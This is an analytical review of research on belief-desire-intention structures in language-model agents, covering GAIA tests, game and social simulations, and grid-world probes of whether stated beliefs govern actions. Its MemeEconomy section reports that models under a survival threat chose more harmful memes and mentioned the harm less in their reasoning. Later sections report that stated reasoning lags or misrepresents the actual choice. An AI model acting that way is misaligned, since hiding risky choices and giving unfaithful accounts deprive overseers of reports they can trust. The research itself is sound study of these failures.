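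The check can also fail when the value is right. If a step saves the pace as `marathon_pace` while the plan expects `denominator`, the program finds no belief by that name. Such mismatches caused some of the test failures and sometimes left later steps waiting for a belief that never appeared.

Even in the report's own sample beliefs for the Kipchoge question, the distance and the runner's speed are both called `target_entity`, so a step that used the name could refer to either. The plans are supposed to be general enough that one written for Kipchoge would also work for a snail crossing the Sahara. The sample plan has general conditions, but its first step is to retrieve Kipchoge's marathon pace. If the agent chose this plan for the snail, the model would have to ignore that step to get the right answer.

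### Passing on a plan library

The agent saves its plans in a file called `plans.json`, and a new agent can load that file when it starts. JaKtA also stores generated plans, but Lawton and colleagues move theirs between agents as part of the experiment. In simulation mode, the agent attempts each question in up to three rounds. After a wrong answer, a model revises the plan for the next round. Eight questions run in parallel, and their plans go into a shared library.

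They tested the agent on the 53 questions of GAIA's easiest level, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model:

| Run | Plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, any of three rounds | 0 | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |
| Single pass with the simulation's plans | 52 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Single pass without plans | 0 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |

The simulation answered seven questions correctly and the single pass five, but the simulation had more chances because a question counted as correct if the agent got it right in any round. Six of the seven correct answers came in the first round, when the agent, like the single pass, had no stored plans to start from. The second round added one and the third none. Lawton and colleagues take the additional answer as evidence that the agent corrects itself, but a second attempt can succeed by chance.

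Chance alone could account for more than that. If every attempt at every question had an independent 9.4% chance of success, three attempts would give

1 − (1 − 0.094)³ ≈ 0.26,

or about 14 correct answers. Real attempts are not independent, because some questions are much harder than others, so a smaller gain is to be expected. The single-pass score is also imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for five out of 53 runs from about 4% to 20%, which easily includes the simulation's result.

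The stored plans did not raise the score, even though they came from a run on the same questions, but Lawton and colleagues see a benefit in the agent's reasoning. On one question, the agent looked up the speed of light when it had no stored plans, but looked up the marathon pace and the distance to the Moon when it had them. It then arrived at 16.95, which was marked wrong because the answer had to be exactly 17. This is a good result for the plan but not evidence of transfer to new problems, because the library already had a plan for this question.

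The most common cause of failure was poor web search. The agent also tended to search the web when the answer was in a file it had been given. Lawton and colleagues rightly conclude that the scores don't measure the value of the BDI design. Measuring it would also require running Qwen3-8B with the same tools but without the BDI cycle, which they did not do. The design might even hurt a weak model's performance, because an error in any model call can make the answer wrong unless the checks catch it. The Kipchoge question takes at least nine calls, four to set up the beliefs, the intention and the plan, and one for each of the plan's five steps.

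### What governs the Utah agent

The accuracy of the agent's beliefs depends on the model and its web searches, and the usual check does not compare those beliefs with anything. There is little evidence on whether the beliefs and plans control what the agent does. Loading the plan library changed the agent's searches for the Kipchoge question in the way a plan should. But there was only one run with the library and one without, and a model's searches can vary between runs even with the same plans. Nobody edited an individual belief to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

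The record of each run includes the question, the tool calls, the answer and the agent's final mental states, so a person can find the step that introduced the speed of light. When the agent ignores a file and searches the web, the record shows the active intention and the search, but no belief or plan that explains why it chose the web over the file.

`currentIntention` also does only part of what an intention does in BDI theory. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of agent designs, proposes that a field holding a task counts as a BDI commitment only if the program records why the task stays active and which events permit the agent to continue, suspend or abandon it. The Utah agent stores the goal and a condition for success, and gives up after a fixed number of cycles. The published design has no condition for dropping an intention that has become impossible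 or pointless. If a web page needed for the answer no longer exists, the agent keeps replanning until it runs out of cycles.

### Choosing between competing goals

Neither ASTRA's sample programs nor the Utah agent uses a model to choose between competing intentions. In AgentSpeak, programmer-defined functions select the next event, the plan and the intention to work on. Waters, Padgham and Sardina point out that researchers had paid almost no attention to choosing intentions and had left programmers to solve the problem for each application. Yao and Logan (2016) present one general solution in *Action-level intention selection for BDI agents*. Their agent uses a tree search to try out possible continuations before each step, and it achieved more goals than earlier methods. Agiollo and Omicini found only three papers that use machine learning to filter intentions, including one on NatBDI,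 and in all three the filtering is implicit in a larger process.

*LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir, 2025) presents a clearer case, though it doesn't describe its system as BDI. The system was built for characters in a simulation that trains firefighters. In the paper's example, a car is on fire with a person named Peter inside, and an extinguisher and a safe zone are nearby. The program lists the currently possible goals, such as saving Peter or putting out the fire. A language model picks one, and a classical planner works out the actions to achieve it.

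This division of labor prevents some of the mistakes in the tic-tac-toe program. The model chooses from a numbered list, and the program lists a goal only if it makes sense in the current situation. For example, "Heal Peter" appears only if Peter is an injured person. Each option also has a fixed logical translation, here `(healed Peter)`, so the planner receives exactly the goal on the list. The program still has to interpret the reply correctly. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* includes a sample exchange where the prompt asks for the number of an option, but the model answers with a paragraph that ends in the right choice.

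The paragraph explains that a firefighter's priority is to save lives. The prompt had just given the model the duty to put out fires and, above all, to save people. The explanation fits the choice, but the exchange doesn't establish that the model chose for that reason.

The design is weakest on commitment. Whenever the character perceives something new, the program prompts the model to choose a goal again. The prompt contains the character's role and personality, the available goals and a list of memories, which are mostly perceptions. As Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir describe it, the prompt does not list the current goal separately. A firefighter who is carrying Peter to safety and notices a second fire might therefore get a new goal. The planner would then produce a valid plan for that goal, and its first step would be to put Peter down. A capable model will usually choose to rescue Peter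 again, but no rule in the program favours continuing a rescue already under way.

Agents in VEsNA, the game-world project that includes ChatBDI, have a temper made of numbers instead. Gatti, Casale and colleagues (2026), in *VEsNA-Pro*, use it to select intentions as well as plans. Traits such as agreeableness have values between −1 and 1. One of the available measures of how well a plan suits an agent is

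fit = 1 − (1 / 2n) Σ |aᵢ − pᵢ|,

where n is the number of traits the plan mentions, and aᵢ and pᵢ are the agent's and the plan's values for each. For an agent with an agreeableness of 0.8, a plan to help a colleague, marked +1, has a fit of 0.9. A plan to refuse, marked −1, has a fit of 0.1. The agent helps, and anyone with the numbers can calculate how far its agreeableness would have to fall before it refused. To find out how much the words "above all" contribute to the firefighter's choice, somebody would have to delete them from the prompt and run the simulation again.

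## Beliefs, desires and intentions as a prompt format

In the firefighter simulation, a program lists the goals a model may choose from, and a planner works out the actions. Some systems have no such program or planner and keep only the BDI vocabulary. They prompt a language model to write a belief, a desire and an intention before it names an action.

*A Structured Prompting based on Belief-Desire-Intention Model* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version, which used the three categories to structure prompts for GPT-4 so that it would propose services before anybody requested them and explain why. A household robot prompted this way might write that a guest has come in from the rain (belief), that the guest should be comfortable (desire) and that it will fetch a towel (intention). In preliminary experiments, Jang and colleagues found the format effective for both plans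 and explanations. However, an explanation can help its reader even if the written belief played no part in producing the plan.

Gondo and colleagues (2024) put BDI logic into the prompts for agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify and vote out the werewolves hidden among them. They compared agents in five-player games by how often they won and how often they voted against werewolves. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), which describes another Werewolf agent, lists this work among several attempts to add BDI reasoning or hand-designed strategies to language models.

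### A vote without an interpreter

An invented turn in a five-player game shows what the format leaves out.

1. The game program sends the model the rules, the conversation so far and the required format.
2. The model writes a belief: "Player 3 is probably the werewolf." This is a sentence in a reply, and no interpreter adds it to a belief base.
3. The model writes a desire, "I want the village to win", and an intention, "I will vote for player 3." There is no plan library, so the intention does not have to match a plan.
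4. The model names an action. Everything it has written so far is now part of its input, which makes a vote for player 3 likely. No rule requires it.
5. The game program extracts the action and carries it out. If the model has written "vote for player 4", player 4 gets the vote.
6. On the next turn, the program sends a new prompt. Unless it copies the earlier reply into that prompt, the suspicion of player 3 is gone, and the model may suspect somebody else without any event to explain the change.

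A Jason programmer could write the vote as one plan:

```
+!vote : suspect(P) <- vote(P).
```

If player 3 is the only suspect in the belief base, this plan can't produce a vote for player 4. The suspicion stays in the belief base until the program removes it.

A capable model will rarely write an intention and then contradict it in the next line. When its vote for player 3 matches its written belief, the belief may have led to the vote, or the model may have already been likely to vote for player 3 because of something else in the prompt and written a belief to match.

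### Beliefs that last longer than a turn

By 2026, researchers were using BDI prompts to simulate whole communities, and some had added storage. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *POSIM*, simulated users of the Chinese social network Weibo during public controversies. Their program calls a model separately for belief, desire and intention, and it carries beliefs over from one step to the next:

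Bₜ = f(Bₜ₋₁, Pₜ, Mₜ, Φ)

Here f is the language model, Bₜ₋₁ the previous beliefs, Pₜ what the user currently sees and Mₜ a selection of memories. Φ is a set of instructions that describe human biases, such as accepting only news that fits one's views. The beliefs include a fixed identity, opinions about the event and six emotions, each a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary code makes the emotions fade exponentially, so a developer can calculate a user's anger an hour ahead if nothing else happens.

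The model determines what the angry user posts. One call turns the beliefs into motives, each with a strength from "very low" to "very high", and the next turns the beliefs and motives into a like, a comment or a post. Zhang and colleagues call this an auditable chain, in contrast to a single black-box call. A person can read the text between the calls, but each call is still a black box.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the BDI step at the end of a longer chain. Each of 18 simulated villagers first produces an emotional reaction to the others, a moral judgment of them and an updated sense of who is close. The villager then decides how to divide its labor among three products. Ji and colleagues evaluated the simulation mainly by village-wide patterns, such as lasting specialization and cooperation within clans, which can be realistic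 even if individual villagers' stated beliefs have little to do with their choices.

*From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the BDI component itself. Its agents decide whether to join collective projects and whether to keep their promises. Removing the BDI module cut the cooperation rate by 71.6%, and Ling and colleagues concluded that the module is the core of decision-making. But the language model also weighs the situation and chooses an action in that module, so removing it doesn't show whether the headings "belief", "desire" and "intention" contribute anything. A better control would keep the same model and information but ask for the decision in another format.

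Even when these agents store beliefs, they have no equivalent of an intention that stays active until the program completes or drops it. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that agents in social simulations drift out of their roles and forget their goals, and that no language-model architecture yet formally tracks commitments.

### Choosing memes to survive

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses the format to compare what models write about their choices with the choices themselves. In its simulation, a model plays an investor in internet memes. Each round, the model reads a news article and an online discussion about a real event, such as Boris Johnson getting stuck on a zipline. It then picks a meme and a Reddit community to post it in. The post earns or loses karma, Reddit's measure of approval.

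Sakib and colleagues sorted the memes into five tiers. The fifth, "harmful", covers slurs, mockery of groups such as disabled people, invented claims presented as fact, and calls for harm presented as jokes. One edited photo, for example, shows Johnson with a noose. The model doesn't receive the tiers, but its prompt includes a warning that edgy or offensive memes have a 30% chance of removal, which lowers karma.

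In the normal condition, the model starts with 15,000 karma and has a target of 25,000. In the other, the survival condition, it starts in deficit and has a target of 50,000. According to the survival prompt, the agent will be eliminated if it falls to 10,000, its losing streak is due to "conservative play", and it must increase its karma dramatically.

The model replies in three blocks, the same in both conditions:

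| Block | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Belief | a summary of the event, the audience's reaction, and which memes fit |
| Desire | a priority (karma, ethics or low risk), a tolerance for risk, and reasons |
| Intention | the chosen meme and community, a yes-or-no field for acknowledging risk, and reasons |

Sakib and colleagues tested ten models, none of them among the strongest at the end of 2026. They counted an acknowledgment of harm whenever the Belief block for a harmful choice contained a word from a fixed list, such as "offensive", "risky" or "banned". The results, rounded to whole percentages, were:

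| Model | Harmful choices, normal | Harmful choices, survival | Acknowledged, normal | Acknowledged, survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 100% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 58% | 42% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 38% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 57% | 80% | 73% |
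| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 45% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 90% | 27% | 19% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% | 85% | 29% | 39% |

The share of harmful choices rose in every model, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The increase was present from the start and barely changed over the rounds.

To find the cause, Sakib and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt separately, using three models and the same 33 events. Threatening language alone did not increase harmful choices, and neither did a higher target or an instruction to pursue karma aggressively. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. The full survival prompt raised it by about 10 percentage points over the mildest version, with a 95% interval from 2 to 19. The same three models had shown an average rise of about 17 points in the main experiment, so the effect is probably real but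 smaller than it appears in the first table.

The harmful choices were also bad investments. In the best-fitting community, a harmless joke with base popularity b earns 6b karma. Allowing for removal, a harmful meme earns on average

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

Harmful memes had slightly higher base popularity, but the best one was worth less karma than the best harmless joke in all 98 events tested. A model that names karma as its priority and picks the harmful meme is therefore acting against its stated desire. Sakib and colleagues suggest that models expect edgy content to earn more karma. But the Belief block has no field for expected karma, so the belief that would explain the choice may not appear there.

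### Harmful choices with fewer warnings

The average share of harmful choices with an acknowledgment fell from 73% in the normal condition to 47% in the survival condition. It fell in nine models and rose in Gemma3-27B. GPT-5.1 used a warning word before every harmful choice in the normal condition but before fewer than half in the survival condition, where it also chose harmful memes more often. Sakib and colleagues call this suppression and argue that pressure makes misbehavior harder to see. The Belief blocks were about as long in both conditions, so the model was not just writing less.

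Two further experiments support their reading. Sakib and colleagues showed models 92 memes outside the market and asked whether each was harmful, and the models labelled 81 of them harmful. In the market under pressure, the Belief blocks contained warning words for only 49 of the same memes. Some of the gap may come from the difference in prompts, since the first test asked about harm directly and the Belief block asked which memes fit the event.

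In the other experiment, the model advised a client who faced the same pressure instead of investing for itself. Across three models, acknowledgments rose by an average of 12.6 points and harmful choices by 9.1 points. The rise in acknowledgments fits the idea that a model writes less about harm when its own survival is at stake. However, most of that rise came from Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.1 barely changed, from 73% to 75%. The 73% is surprising because GPT-5.1 had acknowledged only 43% of its harmful choices under pressure in the main experiment.

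The sample sizes help explain such swings. Sakib and colleagues say all their experiments used a sample of 98 events, but no whole number out of 98 gives GPT-5.1's rates of 39.13% and 60.87%. Counts of 9 and 14 out of 23 give both. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash fit 6 harmful choices in the normal condition, all acknowledged, and 13 under pressure, 6 of them acknowledged. If those are the real counts, the number of acknowledged choices stayed at 6 under pressure, and the model made 7 additional harmful choices without a warning word.

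Those additional choices could have been milder memes. Sakib and colleagues re-examined 380 harmful-tier choices and judged 228 of them to be merely edgy. Models had acknowledged risk less often for these (41%) than for the genuinely harmful ones (59%). Pressure could therefore lower the acknowledgment rate by changing which memes a model picks, without changing what it writes about any given meme. Comparing Belief blocks about the same meme in both conditions would settle this.

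The word list is also a rough measure. It matches parts of words, so "ban" inside "husband" counts as an acknowledgment. "Crude oil" in a summary of a shipping blockade also counts, but "this one mocks a man's disability" doesn't because it contains no word on the list. Three language models judged 130 of the Belief blocks, and the list's agreement with their majority vote was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

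Warnings do not disappear from the reply as a whole, either. In the Intention block's yes-or-no field for acknowledging risk, "yes" answers become more common under pressure. Sakib and colleagues reasonably exclude this field because it seems to capture willingness to take a risk. Still, a person who read all three blocks would often find the danger mentioned, as the possible loss of karma.

### Traces as behavioral probes

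Sakib and colleagues treat the three blocks as "behavioral probes rather than ground-truth cognition", because language models often invent reasons after the fact. A fall in acknowledgments is therefore a change in what the model reports, and doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognizing harm. This is the right way to read the data, but Sakib and colleagues depart from it in one passage, where they conclude that pressure "changes what the model wants, not what the model sees". The experiment measured choices and written statements, neither of which directly measures what a model wants.

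Several of the published traces look like rationalizations. In one, the Desire block lists a failing portfolio and a conservative strategy as reasons for taking a high risk, repeating the survival prompt almost point by point. In two others, the agent is comfortably ahead and gives plausible reasons for different choices, though a comfortable lead could have justified either. It takes a medium risk in one trace because it has no need for a "desperate shock play", and a high risk in the other because it can absorb the penalty.

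To check whether the format was causing the behavior, Sakib and colleagues also removed the belief, desire and reasoning fields for two models and asked only for a meme and a community. The rise in harmful choices under pressure shrank from 21.7 to 15.6 points for GPT-5.1 and stayed at about 19 for Gemini 3 Flash. The survival prompt shifts the choices even when the model writes down no desire. In Jason, by contrast, removing the agent's goals and beliefs would leave the interpreter with nothing to select a plan for.

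The format can be useful even if the beliefs, desires and intentions a model writes down do not cause its behavior. Bădică and colleagues doubt that language models have beliefs or desires in the human sense, but see BDI as a clear and explainable "skeleton" for an agent's behavior. A fixed field for priorities lets researchers compare thousands of stated motives with the choices that follow. It also lets them distinguish a model that calls a meme "offensive" but posts it anyway from one that never mentions the problem, and the two might need different remedies.

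Sakib and colleagues then trained a small model, MemeAgent, to read the traces and block harmful choices. It was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of three larger models without this training. But its input included the meme's tier, and a choice was supposed to be blocked exactly when the tier was "harmful", so the model could have scored well by reading the tier alone. Sakib and colleagues leave a test without the tier to future work. Until then, MemeAgent's accuracy is only weak evidence that the written beliefs are useful.

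### Beliefs that a solver checks

If written beliefs help an agent act, adding them to its prompt should improve its performance. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests this with three agents that supply food, medicine and security to a simulated city. Each agent can move between districts or deliver its own resource. Districts use 10 units of every resource per turn and lose health when stocks fall below 20, so the agents have to coordinate.

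Kostka and Chudziak added two sections to the prompt, separately and together. In one, the agent predicts what the other agents will do, which requires theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds. In the other, it writes its own beliefs about the city. The software translates these beliefs into logic, and a solver looks for contradictions. If the solver finds one, the agent gets an explanation in English and has up to three attempts to revise its beliefs.

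The results differed by model. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every configuration, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower but improved when it had both sections. Llama 3.1 8B improved with predictions about the others but declined when Kostka and Chudziak also added its own beliefs. Weaker models often predicted their partners wrongly and coordinated worse as a result. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that such components don't automatically improve performance. They ran no formal significance tests, and all five models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

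The solver brings this design closer to a BDI program than a bare prompt does, but it checks only whether the beliefs are consistent with one another, with the rules and with what the agent already knows. An agent that wrongly believes a distant district has plenty of food can pass. Once the beliefs pass, the solver doesn't check the action against them. An agent could write that district 4 urgently needs medicine and then move away from it, and the simulation would accept the move as long as it was legal. The written beliefs always came with the solver and the chance to revise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing a belief from the effect of correcting it.

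### Editing the belief before the choice

A belief stated early in the reply can influence the choice that follows, which is the best reason to think that the format could affect the decision. On the rationalization view, this influence is possible, but the prompt has usually determined the choice already. Beliefs and choices would agree on either view, so collecting more traces will not show which is right.

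Changing the belief would. In a round of MemeEconomy, a researcher could stop the model after the Belief block and replace "Option B is a clever play on the news" with "Option B is a cruel joke about a disabled man". The model would then write the rest of the reply, with the article, the memes and the karma balance unchanged. After many repetitions of both versions, the effect of the edit is

Δ = P(picks B | edited belief) − P(picks B | original belief).

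If the belief governs the choice as its content implies, Δ should be clearly negative when the agent's stated priority is ethics, and smaller when it is karma. If the belief is only a rationalization, Δ should be near zero. With 100 repetitions of each version, the 95% margin of error would be at most about 14 percentage points, small enough to detect a large effect.

The experiment would need a second edit that rewords the belief without changing its meaning, since a model may react to any unfamiliar sentence. Changing the priority from karma to ethics would test the Desire block in the same way. Researchers could also have the model choose the meme first and write its beliefs afterward. If the choices stayed the same, the model did not need the written beliefs to make them.

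Sakib and colleagues did not run these tests, although other researchers have made similar interventions on reasoning text. POSIM has much of the software needed to run them. It saves snapshots of the whole simulation and can restart from the same snapshot under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues use this feature to compare government responses to a scandal. A researcher could also use it to change one user's stored opinion, keep the other users the same and see what that user posts next.

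## A grid-world experiment on whether beliefs govern action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on a much simpler task, where a short program can calculate every correct move. They estimated a language model's beliefs and values, compared them with its moves, and then altered its reasoning to see whether the moves changed.

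### A key, a door and a goal

The agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid of walls and open cells. A locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to fetch a key first. It picks up the key by stepping onto it and can then pass through the door. A smaller, invented grid would look like this as text:

```
# # # # # # #
# A . # . G #
# . . D . . #
# K . # . . #
# # # # # # #
```

`A` is the agent, `K` the key, `D` the door, `G` the goal and `#` a wall. One shortest route goes down twice to the key, up once, right twice to the door, right twice more, then up to the goal. The agent stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall, or into the door without the key.

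Before each move, the program sends the model the whole grid and a note on whether it has the key, but no record of earlier moves. The model is gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. It writes out its reasoning and then names one of the four directions. Okcu and colleagues collected 200 runs with 3,194 moves. For comparison, they also made the model name a direction without reasoning first.

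### Estimating beliefs and values

The task's state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's belief about the state from its activations, the numbers that the network computes for each token. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact such as the agent's position from the activations. Some probes used activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, and others used those from the last three tokens of the reasoning. Each probe outputs probabilities, and together these give a distribution q(s) over the possible states.

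On states withheld from training, the probes' predictions about the key and the door were always correct before reasoning and correct about 89% of the time after it. Their predictions of position were less accurate. The cell rated most probable was correct in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 39 open cells. The predicted cell was at most one cell away from the correct one in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after.

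Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had found a similar decline with the same model. The accuracy of the map they decoded fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. They suggest that the activations shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next move. If so, the model has not necessarily become less certain of its location, even though a probe decodes that location less accurately.

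Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly, asking, for example, whether the cell to its left was a wall. When they compared the two methods on 15 states, the model's answers about walls were always right, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. But each question starts a separate run of the model, which may work out an answer that played no part in its move. They therefore based the belief-action gap on the probes alone.

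Judging a move also requires some measure of what the model wants. Okcu and colleagues inferred this from its choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It gives each state s a value g(s) and assumes that the model tends to choose moves that lead to valuable states:

P(a | s) = exp g(T(s, a)) / Σ exp g(T(s, b))

Here T(s, a) is the state that follows from move a, and the sum runs over all four moves b. Okcu and colleagues chose the values that made the formula best predict the model's moves. They fitted one set of values to the immediate moves and another to the moves after reasoning.

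### The belief-action gap

With a belief and a set of values, one can calculate how good each move looks from the model's point of view. Let E be the average over the states in q, weighted by their probabilities. For a chosen move a, the belief-action gap is

R = max E[g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where the maximum is over the four moves b. R is the value lost by not choosing the best move given the belief. A second quantity is the value of perfect information:

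I = E[max g(T(s, b))] − max E[g(T(s, b))].

I is what the agent would gain, on average, if it learned the true state before choosing. The sum R + I is the expected regret, the average shortfall compared with an agent that always knows the state and picks the best move.

Suppose the agent gives one state a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Going left is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and going right is the reverse. On average, left is worth 0.7 and right 0.3. If the agent goes right, R is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent that knew the state would always get 1, so I is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the total regret is R + I = 0.7. If the agent goes left, R is 0 and the regret of 0.3 comes entirely from uncertainty.

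The table below gives the averages for gpt-oss-20b. The last two columns cover the 762 moves made in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All moves, before reasoning | All moves, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
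| Expected regret R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Entropy measures how widely a belief spreads its probability over states. After reasoning, R fell by 43% although the decoded belief had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about its situation more precise.

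### Other explanations for the smaller gap

The inferred values give this conclusion only weak support. On states withheld from fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the immediate moves and 45.2% of the moves after reasoning, while random guessing among four directions would get 25%. The immediate moves also heavily favored some directions, so always guessing the most common one might have beaten 29.2%. A large R can mean that the model acted against its values or that the estimate of those values is wrong. The two sets of values come from separate fits, so part of the change in R may reflect a change in the measurement. R still fell when Okcu and colleagues varied the value model's setting for how strongly values affect choices, but that doesn't remove this problem.

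A more diffuse belief can also lower R without any improvement in the action. In the example, if the probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.45 and the agent still goes right, R falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while I rises from 0.3 to 0.45. In the experiment, R also fell and I rose as the belief became more diffuse. Total regret in new states fell by only 4%. A fairer comparison would score the moves before and after reasoning against the same belief and values.

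The term "uncertainty" is also odd here, since the prompt gives the model its exact position. Some of the spread in q(s) probably comes from the limits of the probes.

A control experiment gives Okcu and colleagues better support. On a different grid, with four rooms, they trained the value model to predict either the language model's moves or those of a planning program that finds shortest routes. With the same activations as input, it predicted 45.4% of the language model's moves and 96.0% of the planner's. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify good moves, but the language model's choices follow that information much less regularly.

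### Walking into a wall it has reported

The plainest evidence of a gap between belief and action comes from three cases in which the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that the direction was blocked. This evidence does not depend on probes or inferred values. A Jason agent with the belief `wall(right)` could not have used a plan whose context was `not wall(right)`. The three cases come from a set of 13 moves that Okcu and colleagues chose mainly because they were failures, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

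The earlier paper *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this problem the "knowing-doing gap". It tests for the gap by having a model calculate a score for every action and then checking whether the model picks the action with the best score.

The problem extends beyond one small model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 18 systems on simulated households, customer service and other tasks. They asked each system what to do next and, separately, a set of factual questions about the same situation. For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where all the factual answers were right. The 85% figure was for GPT-6.1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 18. It is somewhat inflated, because an exact search showed that many of the model's supposed errors in the three simulators were as good as the official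 answer. In one simulator, this was true of 96% of the supposed errors in situations where its factual answers were all right.

Arghal and colleagues compared the moves of gpt-oss-20b with the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Those moves look like sensible navigation based on imprecise beliefs about the grid, although the imprecision may again come partly from the probe.

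### The choice settles before the model writes it down

To find out when the model makes its choice, Okcu and colleagues cut off its reasoning at up to 80 points per move and made it name a direction each time. They counted a choice as settled at the first cut after which the preferred direction never changed. Over 1,276 moves, the median choice settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred direction changed six times on average before settling. The probability of the direction the model eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

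For 753 of these moves, they found a sentence in which the model committed itself to a choice. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one case (99.87%), with a median lead of 523 tokens. When the model writes "so I should go right", it would usually have given the same answer several paragraphs earlier.

Such a lead is likely because a written commitment tends to come late in the reasoning. By definition, it must state a conclusion, and no later sentence may mention a different direction. In 63% of the moves, the model had already mentioned some direction as a candidate by the time its preference settled. The reasoning up to that point may well have shaped the choice.

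Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this on mathematics problems, also with gpt-oss-20b. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning before the step where the answer settled, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after that step. The later text had much less effect on the answer, even though it often contained phrases that looked like careful checking.

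The timing depends on the model and the task. On Scalena and colleagues' four problem sets, gpt-oss-20b settled after 43% to 68% of its reasoning, but a Gemma 4 model settled after only 13% to 23%. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger models in *Reasoning Theater*. They could decode the final answer from the activations almost from the start on questions that mostly required recall, but on difficult science questions it emerged gradually as the models reasoned. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision about whether to intervene becomes readable only toward the end of its reasoning, while a version that answers directly has decided before it writes any explanation.

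In a BDI agent, a change of plan normally follows a change of belief or some other event. Okcu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by asking six questions throughout the reasoning: whether each of the four neighboring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred direction changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 happened while all six answers were correct.

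The six answers leave out a lot, though. In a left-to-right corridor with the goal in the middle, the agent has walls above and below it on either side of the goal, so all six answers are the same, but the correct moves are opposite. Li and colleagues turn this into a general test for such questions. If no single action is right in every state that shares the same answers, the answers can't determine the correct action, and a wrong action after correct answers may be due to a fact the questions didn't cover. For example, the model's belief about which way the corridor led may have changed.

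### Editing the text and editing the network

The cuts show when a choice settles but not what causes it, so Okcu and colleagues also changed the reasoning. In one experiment, they took the prompt from one move and continued it with reasoning from another move that had ended in a different direction. They tested 396 of these pairs, making the model choose immediately each time. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction favored by the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of it they had transplanted, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen for the prompt. The correct grid was still in the prompt, but the model mostly followed text about a different position. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

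In a second experiment, they added one sentence, which claimed that another look at the grid had shown the model's second choice to be the correct move. They report the results for 201 cases, grouped by the probability that the model had given to its eventual move:

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
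| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred direction in only 9.6% of cases, so the suggestion's effect came mainly from its content. Even a settled preference is therefore easy to overturn from outside. But the model had to answer immediately after the added sentence. If it had continued, it might have checked the grid and rejected the suggestion.

Both experiments leave open whether beliefs control the action. The added sentence names a move, so it works more like an intention than a belief. The transplanted reasoning contains both a description of the other position and an argument for a move, and either could be responsible for the action. Neither experiment changed only a belief, for example by replacing "the cell on the right is open" with "the cell on the right is a wall".

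Okcu and colleagues then edited the activations for the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A probe could predict fairly well from these activations how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another case never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations for these tokens, at the most effective layer they tested, produced it in 20.8% of cases.

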